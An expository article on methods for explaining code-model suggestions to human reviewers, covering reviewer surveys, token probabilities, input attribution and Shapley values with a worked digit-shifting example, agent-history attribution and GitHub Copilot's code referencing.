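# Explaining the suggestions of code models to software reviewers: methods and evidence

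## What a code reviewer must decide, and what an explanation can tell them

In code review, a developer examines another author's change to a program before it joins the shared code. That author is now often a code model, a language model that generates or edits code. Some code models complete a line while a programmer types. Others work inside coding agents, which read files, run tools and make changes in many steps across a repository (a project's stored code and its history). A suggestion is anything such a model proposes, from one line to a change in dozens of files, and a person often has to accept, repair or reject it.

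Researchers and toolmakers have developed several aids for that decision. Some tools mark the parts of the request that shaped the code, or search for similar code elsewhere. Others use the model's probabilities or internal states to colour the lines most likely to be wrong, and many assistants write a paragraph of reasons. All of these are called explanations and can look similar on a reviewer's screen, but they rest on very different evidence.

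### Code review and the pull request

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces organised review to the inspections that Michael Fagan described in 1976, which were meetings with assigned roles, a moderator and written checklists. Open-source projects, whose contributors could not meet, later moved review to mailing lists. A developer posted a patch (a text file recording the changes), and anyone interested replied by email. GitHub, a code-hosting website launched in 2008, popularised the pull request, which most teams now use. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that others review before a maintainer merges it into the project.

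A pull request centres on a diff, which lists the lines that the change removes and adds. It also includes a written description, automated test results and a comment thread. The reviewer has to judge whether the code does what it was meant to do, whether it breaks anything else, and whether the team can maintain it. The diff alone seldom gives enough information to decide. According to Kamalı and colleagues, reviewers' main difficulty is still understanding the reasons for a change and its effects on behaviour.

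Code models make that difficulty more pressing because they have reduced the effort of writing code more than the effort of checking it. Kamalı and colleagues cite research in which AI assistants sped up individual coding tasks by more than 50%, while AI-generated contributions needed more rounds of review than human ones.

### What reviewers require before they approve

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about pull requests written by people and pull requests written mainly by AI. Of these practitioners, 78.2% had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. When rating their trust before detailed inspection, 64.9% rated the AI-authored pull requests lower, 24.3% rated both kinds the same and 10.9% rated the AI-authored ones higher. Before approving AI-authored pull requests, 61.1% required more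 evidence than they did for those written by people.

Respondents also said they would be stricter with AI-authored work when part of a change was probably not wrong but they could not verify it in the time available. In that case, 43.9% would block approval of AI-authored work until someone resolved the question, compared with 19.4% for human-authored work. The share who would approve the change and write the doubt down was 5.5% for AI-authored work and 19.8% for human-authored work.

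Respondents also relied on different evidence for human and AI-authored pull requests. For human ones, the most common ground for approval was a set of tests covering the risky behaviour (41.0%). For AI-authored ones, it was the reviewer's own reasoning through the critical cases, which rose from 28.5% to 55.2% while tests fell to 23.8%. Only 15.9% named the author's explanation as the deciding evidence for human work, and 8.8% named the prompter's explanation or the description for AI work, a drop that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." These answers suggest that an explanation will rarely be the reason for approval, but it can still help by leading the reviewer to the cases worth thinking through.

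All of these findings are self-reported. Rahman and colleagues did not watch anyone review code, and people who say they would block a doubtful change may approve it when they are busy. The human version of each question also came first, on the same page as the AI version, which may have increased the difference between the answers. The figures show the standards reviewers say they apply, but not how many faults they catch.

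### How a code model produces code

A code model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a name or an operator like ">=". Its input is the prompt and any context the tool supplies, such as the open file, related files or the output of a failed test. The model uses this input to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the input, and repeats the process until the suggestion is complete.

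Between input and output the text passes through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds a hidden state for each token, a vector of numbers, often thousands of them, that encodes what the model has computed about the token and the text before it. The last hidden state yields a score z for each candidate token v, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

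p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The generation probability of a token is the value that the model gave it at the moment of producing it. For a whole suggestion y of n tokens, written in response to a context c, the values multiply:

P(y | c) = p(y_1 | c) × p(y_2 | c, y_1) × … × p(y_n | c, y_1, …, y_(n−1))

These probabilities measure how likely the text is to come next, not whether the program works. A model may give the variable name "s" a low probability merely because "digits" would have served as well. Joint probability also falls with length, so sixty tokens with a probability of 0.97 each have a joint probability of about 0.16, even if the code is flawless. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers and that reasoning contains a mistaken comparison, the model may copy the mistake into the code with a probability close to 1.

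### An error of one token

A small example shows what the different kinds of explanation could contribute. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, programming tasks from several collections, including HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems that adds tests to the earlier HumanEval. In one HumanEval+ problem, the function must shift the digits of a number to the right, moving digits that fall off the end to the front. Shifting 100 by 2 gives "001". The task also has a special rule: "If shift > number of digits, return digits reversed."

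GPT-4o's solution was wrong in a single token, the operator ">=" (greater than or equal to) on the third line. A minimal function with the same fault looks like this:

```python
def circular_shift(x, shift):
    s = str(x)
    if shift >= len(s):
        return s[::-1]
    return s[len(s) - shift:] + s[:len(s) - shift]
```

The second line turns the number into text, and the third compares the shift with the number of digits. Take 12 shifted by 2. The shift equals the number of digits and does not exceed it, so the special rule should not apply; both digits travel once round the circle and the right answer is "12". The faulty comparison counts equality as enough, and the function returns the reversed digits, "21". As a diff, the repair is:

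```diff
-    if shift >= len(s):
+    if shift > len(s):
```

The fault is easy to miss because it appears only when the shift equals the number of digits, and even then not for a number such as 11. MacPaw, a software company, publishes a version of the benchmark in the Swift programming language with five checks for this task, and the faulty function would fail only one of them, 12 shifted by 2. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced HumanEval, includes that case in the task description as a worked example. A reviewer who ran the examples in the request would find the error in seconds, without any explanation.

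Many suggestions come without such a convenient check, and most are longer. GPT-4o solved 139 of the 164 HumanEval+ problems at the first attempt. For 22 of the 25 failures, stronger models found a small repair, which replaced 7.5 tokens on average. GPT-4o solved only 49 of 200 functions from real GitHub projects, and the stronger models' repairs to those replaced 44 tokens on average. Newer models do better, but they also write much larger changes. Gros and Devanbu prefer to speak of code that doesn't match the user's intent, because an ambiguous request can lead to an unwanted program even when the model makes no coding mistake. Their working definition of intent is a set of hidden tests, which a reviewer of new code often lacks.

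### Five questions about a suggestion

Input attribution scores each part of the prompt or context by its effect on the output. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate these scores by altering parts of the input and observing what changes. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Software Development Lifecycle* (2025), a survey of the field, suggests that they could reveal a keyword with too much influence on a generated function, or a crucial piece of surrounding code that had none. For the digit-shifting function, a reviewer would want to know whether the worked example with 12 and 2 affected the choice of operator. A low score would be a reason to test the function on that example, but it would not prove the operator wrong, because a model can produce correct code while making little use of an example.

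A reviewer who is worried about copying, or who wants a trusted version of the same routine, will ask where similar code exists. Code referencing searches an index of existing code for matches and shows their source and licence. A match for the digit-shifting function might use ">" where the suggestion has ">=", which would be a useful clue. But a match does not show that the suggestion came from that file, which may not have been in the training data or may have been one of many similar files there. Training-data influence addresses causation by estimating how the output would change if developers removed a training example or changed its weight.

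The question closest to the reviewer's actual decision is how likely the code is to be wrong, and where. A tool can estimate this from generation probabilities, from the differences between several answers to the same request, or from the model's rating of its own work. In the example, the ideal result is a low confidence score on one operator and high scores everywhere else. Such scores are only worth following if they are well calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the code is right. They also don't explain the cause of an error, so a reviewer who sees ">=" marked in red still has to work out what is wrong with it.

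The model's internal states may hold evidence that does not appear in the text. Researchers look for it by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as correctness from the hidden states. They need examples with known answers, such as lines that a later repair changed and lines that it left alone. If a probe gives the third line a high chance of error, the hidden states there resemble those at mistakes in the training examples. This does not show whether the model used that information when it chose the operator.

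Finally, a reviewer can ask the model for its reasons. The answer comes in ordinary language and, unlike a score, can cover intentions, assumptions and rejected alternatives. In *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, Melo (2026) observes that assistants frequently explain what their code does without explaining why it suits the project or which alternatives they considered. For example, a summary of the faulty function ("reverses the digits if the shift is at least as large as their number") would describe the code accurately, but the reviewer would still have to notice that the task had a different rule.

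### Who has the necessary access

Each method depends on how much access the people running it have to the model, and companies that sell closed models decide how much access to give.

| Kind of explanation | Access it needs | Availability with a closed commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | Repeated queries with altered prompts; token probabilities or weights for finer methods | Repeated queries, at a cost; finer methods depend on the vendor |
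| Code referencing | The suggestion's text and an index of existing code | Available to anyone with a suitable index |
| Training-data influence | Training data, and usually weights | The developer |
| Confidence scores | Token probabilities, or text alone for repeated answers and self-ratings | Text-based scores widely; token probabilities for some models |
| Probes | Weights, or the hidden states themselves | The developer |
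| Written reasons | Text | All users |

Every customer can see a model's text output. Vendors also commonly offered token probabilities, but they have been withdrawing them from newer models. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requests can ask for token probabilities only when the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the most capable models in the family, do not support "none", so a team that wants the probabilities has to use GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna with reasoning switched off.

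Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* documents an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Anthropic's Claude. The interface ignores requests for token probabilities and always leaves the corresponding response field empty. J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that these models no longer returned token probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. A reply described this as intended for all the 3.X models.

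Claude can return text labelled as thinking, but Anthropic states in its documentation that this text is a summary and never the raw chain of thought. Even the raw chain of thought would show a reviewer only part of what happened inside the model.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can compute every probability and hidden state. The weights of open models such as Qwen2.5-Coder are free for anyone to download. Training data is less often available, since many developers who publish weights keep the data to themselves.

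A team can get round some of these barriers by feeding code from a closed model into a small open model and examining the small model's states. Gros and Devanbu did this and obtained useful estimates of which lines needed repair in code by far larger models. Their method measures how the small model processes finished code, so it can help to find the faulty operator but gives no evidence of why GPT-4o wrote it.

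Highlights need similar care. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-4o writes review comments, then is prompted again to explain them and highlight the relevant code. The researchers considered using LIME and SHAP but rejected them because these methods mainly suit smaller, accessible models and produce output that developers find hard to interpret during review. Highlights like GPT-4o's are another form of written reasons, but a reviewer could easily mistake them for measurements of the model's workings.

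### Faithful, plausible and useful explanations

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what caused the output. Plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a person, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose a model's explanation of the faulty function said that it used ">=" to guard against shifts that run past the end of the number. Many programmers would accept this, since such checks are common. But the model might have produced ">=" because its training data contained thousands of similar checks, and generated the safety explanation afterwards. A reviewer could not tell from the wording which was true. Experimenters can measure plausibility by asking people, but to test faithfulness they have to intervene, for example by removing the supposed cause from the input and seeing whether the output changes.

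Neither property makes the code right. A faithful explanation of a bad decision may still be valuable if it exposes a neglected requirement. A reviewer does not always need faithfulness. The claim "for 12 and 2 this function returns 21" is about the program, so the reviewer can check it by running the program, wherever the claim came from. Faithfulness is essential when the reviewer wants to infer something from why the model made a suggestion. For example, a reviewer who reads that the model took a security rule into account may infer that it probably did the same in the other forty files.

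Researchers need to measure an explanation's effect on people separately, and studies use at least three metrics. Reported trust is how confident reviewers say they are in the code or the tool. Agreement is the share of cases in which their decision matches the tool's advice. The detection rate is the share of faulty suggestions that they reject or correct. Agreement and detection can differ widely. Suppose 20 of 100 suggestions are faulty, and a tool flags 10 of the faulty ones and 5 sound ones. A reviewer who always follows the tool has 100% agreement and detects 50% of the faults. A second reviewer accepts the 5 sound suggestions that the tool flagged, catches 6 of the faulty ones it missed, and otherwise follows it. This reviewer has 89% agreement and detects 80% of the faults.

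The first reviewer shows overreliance, which means accepting a model's output or advice when it is wrong, and might well report high trust in the tool. Trust can even rise as the quality of the work falls. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 participants worked on security-related programming tasks; those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. Melo therefore aims for appropriate trust, where developers accept useful suggestions and question uncertain ones, and does not count a general rise in trust as success. The detection rate comes closest to measuring what a team needs to know, as long as someone also counts the sound suggestions that were rejected, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%.

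## Finding which parts of the request and surrounding code shaped a suggestion

Input attribution can score single tokens, sentences of the request, files from the repository or steps in an agent's history. In the digit-shifting task, it could separately score the task description, the special rule about reversing the digits and the worked example. The scores do not measure the effect of the training data.

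### Attention, gradients and perturbation

Attention is the operation by which a model combines information from different tokens. Each layer contains several parallel attention heads. When a head processes a token, it gives that token and every earlier one a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1. It then mixes the tokens' information in those proportions. To turn the weights into an attribution, a researcher adds up the weight that each word of the request received while the model was generating the code. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the weights anyway.

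Attention weights are hard to interpret partly because there are so many of them. CodeGen-2.7B, an open code model from Salesforce, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which produce 1,024 weights for every pair of tokens. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, found no consensus on how to combine them: some researchers use only the first layer, while others add up all the layers. Other components in each layer also transform the output of attention, so a token can receive a large weight and still have little effect on the model's output. Attention analysis is still used for code, for instance in *TokenScope* (2026).

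Gradients measure sensitivity. Before the first layer, the model converts each input token into a vector of numbers. A researcher runs the model once and picks an output value F, such as the score for the token ">=". Backpropagation, the procedure that developers also use in training, then works back through the layers to find how fast F would change if the vector x_i of input token i changed slightly:

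s_i = ∂F / ∂x_i

Since x_i has many entries, s_i does too, and the researcher reduces them to one number, for example by summing their absolute values. A common variant first multiplies the gradient by x_i. One backward pass scores every token, but only someone with the model's weights can run it. Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes to a vector, but a user can only delete or replace whole words, which may have a quite different effect.

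Perturbation methods delete or replace part of the input, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. LIME, for example, deletes random sets of tokens, records the effect of each deletion and fits a simple linear model to the results, using its coefficients as the scores. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021) describes an early use at Facebook, where three engineers and researchers saw small input changes that altered a model's prediction and judged whether the original prediction was right. Perturbation works with closed models, and it comes closest to testing faithfulness because it intervenes on the input.

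*From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) divides the field more finely. It lists surrogate methods such as LIME separately and adds decomposition, which works backwards through the model's layers to distribute an output score among the inputs.

### Shapley values, worked by hand

The simplest perturbation method, leave-one-out, deletes one part at a time. It fails when parts overlap. If a request states the same rule twice, deleting either copy leaves the suggestion unchanged, so both copies score zero. The Shapley value deals with this by measuring what a part adds to every possible combination of the others. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members, and SHAP is its best-known application to machine learning.

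Let N be the set of all n parts, and let v(S) be a number describing the output when the prompt contains only the parts in S. The Shapley value of part i is:

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the parts in S come before part i when the parts are added to an empty prompt in random order. The second bracket is the change in the output when part i is added to the parts in S. The Shapley value is therefore the average contribution of a part over all possible orders.

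Take three parts of the digit-shifting request: the description of the shift (D), the special rule (R) and the example with 12 and 2 (E). Let v(S) be the similarity between the code that the model writes from S and the suggestion under review, on a scale from 0 to 1. These values are invented for illustration:

| Parts in the prompt | v(S) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| D | 0.5 |
| R | 0.2 |
| E | 0.2 |
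| D and R | 1.0 |
| D and E | 0.5 |
| R and E | 0.4 |
| D, R and E | 1.0 |

Three parts can be added in six orders. In the order R, D, E, for instance, R raises the similarity from 0 to 0.2, D raises it to 1.0, and E leaves it unchanged.

| Order | D adds | R adds | E adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, R, E | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D, E, R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| R, D, E | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| R, E, D | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
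| E, D, R | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| E, R, D | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For E, it gives 1/3 × 0.2 + 1/6 × (0.5 − 0.5) + 1/6 × (0.4 − 0.2) + 1/3 × (1.0 − 1.0) = 0.10. The three scores add up to 1, which is the difference in value between the full prompt and the empty one.

The example E scores 0.10 because of its effect in shorter prompts that nobody sent, even though deleting it from the full prompt leaves the code unchanged. For a reviewer who wants to know whether E made a difference to this suggestion, leave-one-out is more direct, and it gives E a score of zero.

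The choice of v matters just as much. Replacing ">=" with ">" changes only one token, so a measure of overall similarity would barely change. Someone interested in the operator could instead define v(S) as the share of runs in which the model writes ">=", and might get very different scores from the same prompt.

Exact Shapley values require an output for every subset of parts, and n parts have 2^n subsets. Three parts have 8 subsets, twelve have 4,096, and a prompt of 200 tokens has more than 10^60. Software therefore usually estimates the values by sampling random orders or subsets and averaging the contributions measured in them. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

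Language models add another source of error because the same prompt can produce different code each time. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that the mathematical guarantees of Shapley values assume a deterministic output, and that only some of them hold when the output varies, depending on the implementation. A common remedy is to run each prompt several times. In *CafGa*, Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) request ten responses for each altered prompt and use the share that meets a chosen condition, which takes ten times as many model requests.

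### From tokens to meaningful blocks

Scores for single tokens are hard to use because they highlight scattered parts of a prompt, often fragments of words, while programmers think in terms of requirements. Several researchers have tried to group the tokens by the structure of the code. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes three such methods, including doCode and ASTrust. doCode uses causal inference to estimate how properties of code, such as its syntax, affect a model's predictions. ASTrust attaches the model's confidence to elements of the syntax tree, which represents a program as nested statements and expressions.

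CodeQ, the method of *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (2025), looks for a small set of input tokens that is enough to produce a given output token. It uses a greedy search that repeatedly adds the input token that most raises the output token's probability. It then groups these tokens into concepts and counts how often the model relies on each concept across many predictions. According to Vitale and colleagues, all three methods need the model's internal states or token probabilities, which rules out many commercial models.

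FeatureSHAP needs only the model's input and output text. It splits the input into blocks. For a written request, GPT-4.1-mini marks the boundaries, and the software checks that the pieces, joined together, reproduce the original exactly. For code, a parser separates the function's declaration from its top-level statements. FeatureSHAP then deletes combinations of blocks, runs the model on what remains and compares each output with the original output. It measures the similarity of code outputs with CodeBLEU, which combines overlapping sequences of tokens, similarity of syntax trees and similarity in how data flows between variables. From these similarities it estimates a Shapley value for each block. A prompt of 200 tokens might contain only 8 blocks, which reduces the number of subsets from 2^200 to 256.

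Nobody knows the correct scores for a real prompt, so Vitale and colleagues added text that should score close to zero. They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, and GPT-4.1-nano. In the easier test, they inserted a nonsensical sentence, such as one about zebras navigating caves by sonar, and kept only the prompts whose output did not change. On programming tasks from BigCodeBench, the added sentence received average scores of 0.010 to 0.029, compared with 0.161 to 0.180 under random scoring.

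The harder test used a sentence from another task in the same collection. Besides random scores, the comparison included scores from GPT-5-mini, which read the prompt and the output and estimated how much each block had contributed. These are the average scores of the irrelevant sentence in code generation, where lower is better:

| Model under study | Prompts kept | FeatureSHAP | GPT-5-mini's estimates | Random scores |
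|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 114 | 0.009 | 0.028 | 0.157 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 210 | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 145 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 54 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.163 |

FeatureSHAP did slightly better than GPT-5-mini on the Qwen models, and the two did not differ significantly on GPT-4.1-nano. A language model can recognise a stray sentence by its meaning, without any evidence about what the model being explained used, so a similar score does not mean that its estimates are equally faithful.

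The test used by Vitale and colleagues is easier to pass than it looks. They kept only cases where the added sentence left the output unchanged, so deleting it from the full prompt would have no effect. This partly determined the low scores in advance, although the sentence could still matter in shorter prompts. The size of this effect is unclear because the paper describes the scores as exact but also reports a sampling ratio of 0. If the software mostly deleted one block at a time, the low scores were almost guaranteed.

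The selection also removed the cases a reviewer would most want to know about, in which irrelevant text distracted the model. The test excluded about 13% of BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks because they had more than 12 blocks, and most of the rest because adding the borrowed sentence changed the output.

A low score for irrelevant text also doesn't show that the relevant blocks have the right scores. CafGa, a tool by Boyle and colleagues, checks this by deleting the highest-scoring parts first and plotting how quickly the model's answer changes. If the scores are faithful, the answer should change early. Users can also choose where to divide the text into parts. In one example, a model had to decide whether to recommend a steak tartare restaurant to a customer who disliked raw meat. Splitting two long sentences into phrases raised the fidelity score from 0.77 to 0.96. A team can run the same check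 on its own prompts and compare the result with deleting parts in random order.

### What the FeatureSHAP survey measured

Vitale and colleagues also surveyed 37 people recruited through their own academic networks. Nearly half were doctoral students, 21.6% were master's students and 18.9% worked in industry. Each participant saw six examples from GPT-4.1-nano, three of generated code and three of code summaries, with the input blocks coloured by score.

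Participants rated on five-point scales whether the most strongly coloured parts were the most important to the output, and whether the colours helped them understand the output and judge if it matched the input. They also rated whether the colours would help them accept, modify or reject the output. The median rating was 4 for both tasks, but the second code example had a median of 3 on the question about importance.

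The survey measured only opinions. Vitale and colleagues did not test the generated code, compare reviewers with and without the colours, or count the faults anyone found. The question about importance measured plausibility, because participants could answer it only from their own sense of what ought to matter, but the researchers treat it as a measure of faithfulness. One participant warned that the colours might lead someone to accept code that handled the highlighted requirements well and neglected the others.

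### Influence and correctness

The parts of a request that people consider important are often not the parts a model uses. Kou and colleagues asked two experienced programmers to mark the important words in 1,138 short Python tasks, and compared their choices with attribution scores for six models. The programmers marked about 7 of the 30 words in an average task. Agreement was low for every model, staying below 0.3 even with the attribution method that matched the programmers best overall (0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). GPT-4's scores matched the programmers' choices least, yet it solved by far the most tasks, 67% against 23.7% for the next best model.

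Li, McMillan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*, compared models' SHAP scores with the eye movements of 27 programmers summarising Java code. For any one model, the scores correlated significantly with the programmers' gaze on at most 22% of the 68 functions, and closer agreement was not associated with better summaries. A highlight in an unexpected place is therefore weak evidence that the code is wrong.

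Kou and colleagues also examined 211 wrong programs, 172 from CodeGen-2.7B and 39 from GPT-4, to see whether the scores could explain the mistakes. They judged that 57 of them (27%) could be explained:

| Pattern in the scores | Wrong programs |
|---|---|
| Low scores on a condition or special case | 6 |
| Low scores on a descriptive word, such as "largest" | 13 |
| Low scores on the operation to perform | 6 |
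| Low scores on a data type | 7 |
| High scores on the right word, but the wrong code for it | 25 |

One task was to match an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s. CodeGen gave low scores to the phrase about zero or more, and its function required at least one "b". In another task, "bell" was among the highest-scoring words in a request for the nth Bell number (the number of ways to divide a set into groups), but the model wrote a function for factorials.

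Only 32 of the 211 programs (15%) fit the idea that the model had overlooked something in the request. The share may be even lower for current models, since the scores explained just 3 of GPT-4's 39 errors. The 15% is also hard to interpret because Kou and colleagues did not look for the same patterns in correct programs, where important words may also have low scores.

A requirement with a score near zero is therefore a reason to write a test, but not proof of an error. Vitale and colleagues note that the model may have ignored the requirement or met it anyway. A high score does not show that the model met the requirement either. In the invented figures for the digit-shifting task, the special rule accounts for 0.35 of the total, but the function still implements it wrongly, so a reviewer who relied on the score would miss the error.

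### What to put in place of the deleted text

Deleting a word can break a sentence, and the model's output may then change because the sentence is broken rather than because that word mattered. In Kou and colleagues' comparison, the method that best matched programmers' choices replaces each word with one that BERT, a small language model, predicts is likely in that position. Its top five words overlapped with the programmers' choices by 45.7% on average across the five open models, compared with 30.6% for SHAP, which deletes words. Agreement with programmers doesn't show that a method found the words the model relied on, so this result does not settle which method is better.

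Deletion estimates the effect of having a word at all, while replacement estimates the effect of having that word instead of another. Replacing "largest" with "biggest" should leave the output unchanged, so "largest" will score low no matter how much the model relied on it.

A reviewer with a specific doubt can choose a replacement that tests it. In the digit-shifting task, the reviewer could change "shift > number of digits" to "shift >= number of digits" in the request and run both versions several times. If the model writes ">=" equally often for both, it is not using the distinction that the rule depends on. This test works with any model and directly concerns the faulty line.

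In a separate study by Kou and colleagues, 22 students compared three kinds of highlighting and preferred SHAP. When asked how much they would like to see each kind in real work, they rated SHAP 5.04 out of 7, the gradient version 4.56 and the attention version 3.48. Even after seeing the explanations, 14 of the 22 said they lacked trust in the model. Many wanted to know which part of the request had produced which part of the code, which a single score per word does not show.

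### Files from the rest of the repository

A coding tool usually searches the repository for relevant chunks of code and adds them to what the programmer typed before sending it to the model. How useful one chunk is often depends on the others. An interface declaration may be useless without its implementation, and an old version of a function can undo the benefit of including a new one. *RepoShapley* (Huo, Zeng et al., 2026) uses Shapley values to decide which chunks to keep.

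They define the value of a set of chunks S by how much it helps the model predict the correct code Y, given the surrounding code X in the open file:

v(S) = (1/|Y|) × [ log p(Y | X, S) − log p(Y | X) ]

Here |Y| is the number of tokens in the correct code. A negative value means that the chunks made the correct code less likely. Ten chunks have 1,024 subsets, too many to run through the model for each of the 50,000 training examples that Huo and colleagues prepared. Instead, they test each chunk alone. They then approximate the value of a set by adding the individual effects and passing the sum through an S-shaped curve. The curve flattens as evidence accumulates, so a fifth helpful chunk adds less than the first. Calculating Shapley values from this approximation takes almost no time.

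The approximation can miss context that matters only in combination. If an interface and its implementation each have no effect alone, both score zero, even if together they would be decisive. Huo and colleagues compensate by generating code from a limited number of promising combinations, including pairs and triples, and keeping the set whose output is closest to the correct code. They then train the model to make the same choices about what to keep without access to the correct code.

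Removing the check lowered the share of single-line completions that exactly matched the original from 61.3% to 38.5% for StarCoderBase-1B, the smallest model tested. With the check, the 7-billion-parameter version matched 58.8% of completions involving calls to the project's own functions, compared with 53.6% for an earlier filter that scored each chunk separately. On those tasks, 24% of the chunks that RepoShapley kept had ranked low in the original search.

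These results are good evidence that chunks interact, but the scores would mislead a reviewer. They estimate which chunks would help a model write the correct code, which a reviewer doesn't have. To find out which files shaped a particular suggestion, a tool would have to replace Y with that suggestion.

Even exact Shapley values don't show how inputs interact. If two files contain the same information and either is enough to produce the suggestion, each receives a score of 0.5. Each also receives 0.5 if the suggestion appears only when both files are present, although removing one file then makes the suggestion disappear. A reviewer can tell these cases apart by looking at the outputs for the individual subsets, or at least at the leave-one-out results.

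### Long agent histories

A coding agent may read dozens of files and run many commands before it edits a line. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) divides such a history into components, each a single observation or action, so that each can be scored separately. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of scoring the components on 1,349 agent histories, covering tasks from banking to software development. Language models labelled the main cause of one action in each history, and people reviewed the labels. Leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause first in 53.7% of cases. Incremental attribution, which reveals the history step by step and records how much each step raises the probability of the action, did so in 36.9%.

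When an agent's unsafe action was caused by the step just before it, leave-one-out ranked that step first in 85.2% of cases, but when the cause lay further back, it did so in only 36.8%. Later steps often repeat or build on earlier information, so deleting the step where it first appeared may change little. This is a serious weakness for code review, where an agent may misread a requirement at the start and apply the mistake many steps later.

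Which parts of the input explain an action also depends on the question being asked. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cancels a flight reservation. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it cancelled, while the customer's first message explains which reservation it chose. A single score for "the cause of the action" would mix the two. The paper's method takes a question in ordinary language and compares the action with an alternative that lacks the feature being asked about, such as proceeding without that reservation number. It calculates gradients for the difference and gives extra weight to text related to the question.

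The gradients are computed by running small open models on the finished history, so the method also works for agents that run on closed models. It takes much less computation than perturbation: two forward passes and one backward pass per small model, compared with 41 to 64 forward passes. A combination of three small models found the labelled source in 64.5% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the whole history and asked directly, found it in 60.4%. The histories came from customer service and office tasks, so accuracy may well differ on long coding sessions.

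Liu and colleagues describe their results as traces through the visible history, not as evidence of what happened inside the acting model, which methods such as attribution graphs investigate. A reviewer can check a trace by opening the step it points to and seeing whether the rule or value is there. To establish that the step caused the edit, someone would have to change the step and rerun the agent from there, several times if its behaviour varies.

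## Finding where suggested code may have come from

Input attribution covers only the model's prompt. A reviewer may also want to know whether similar code exists elsewhere, who wrote it and under what licence. Tools that help with this usually show a citation, such as a link to a file or web page. The same link can represent any of three different claims, and a reader can easily assume a stronger one than the tool's evidence supports.

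At its weakest, a citation means only that the suggestion looks like the linked code, which anyone can check by comparing the two. A citation can also mean that the tool gave the model the linked code as context, for example after a web search. The tool's records can confirm this, but only rerunning the model without that code in its context would show whether it affected the suggestion. The strongest claim is that the linked code was in the training data and caused the model to write the suggestion. Testing that directly would require retraining the model without the linked code.

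A suggestion may resemble the linked file even if the model was not trained on that file. Training data can also influence a suggestion that looks nothing like it, because a model may learn a pattern from one kind of program and apply it in another.

### Code referencing in GitHub Copilot

The code referencing feature in GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, can show only that a suggestion resembles public code. GitHub compares each potential suggestion and the code around it against an index of all public repositories on GitHub.com. The comparison uses about 150 characters. The digit-shifting function from the earlier example has 142, counting spaces and line breaks, so a match would have to cover roughly the whole function, not just the line with the wrong operator.

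Users and organisations choose whether Copilot blocks suggestions that match public code or shows them with a reference. If they allow these suggestions, Copilot adds an entry to a log in the editor whenever a programmer accepts one. The entry names the file that received the code and gives the address and licence of each match. One of GitHub's sample entries, for the beginner's exercise FizzBuzz, lists two matching files. Copilot found no licence for one, and the other is under the GPL-3.0, which requires anyone who distributes a program containing the code to release the program's source on the same terms. In Copilot Chat, a link below the answer opens the matches.

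Reviewers will rarely see these references, because less than 1% of suggestions produce a match, according to GitHub. When GitHub announced the feature in 2023, it reported that matches almost never occurred inside an existing application, where the model adapts its code to what is already there. They were far more common in empty or nearly empty files. Matching code often appeared in dozens or hundreds of repositories, sometimes under conflicting licences. A list of these repositories shows that the code is common, but not which copy is the original or which licence applies.

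The absence of a reference is weak evidence that suggested code is original. The index Copilot searches leaves out private repositories and code hosted outside GitHub, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months. Copilot also doesn't check suggestions that the programmer has altered.

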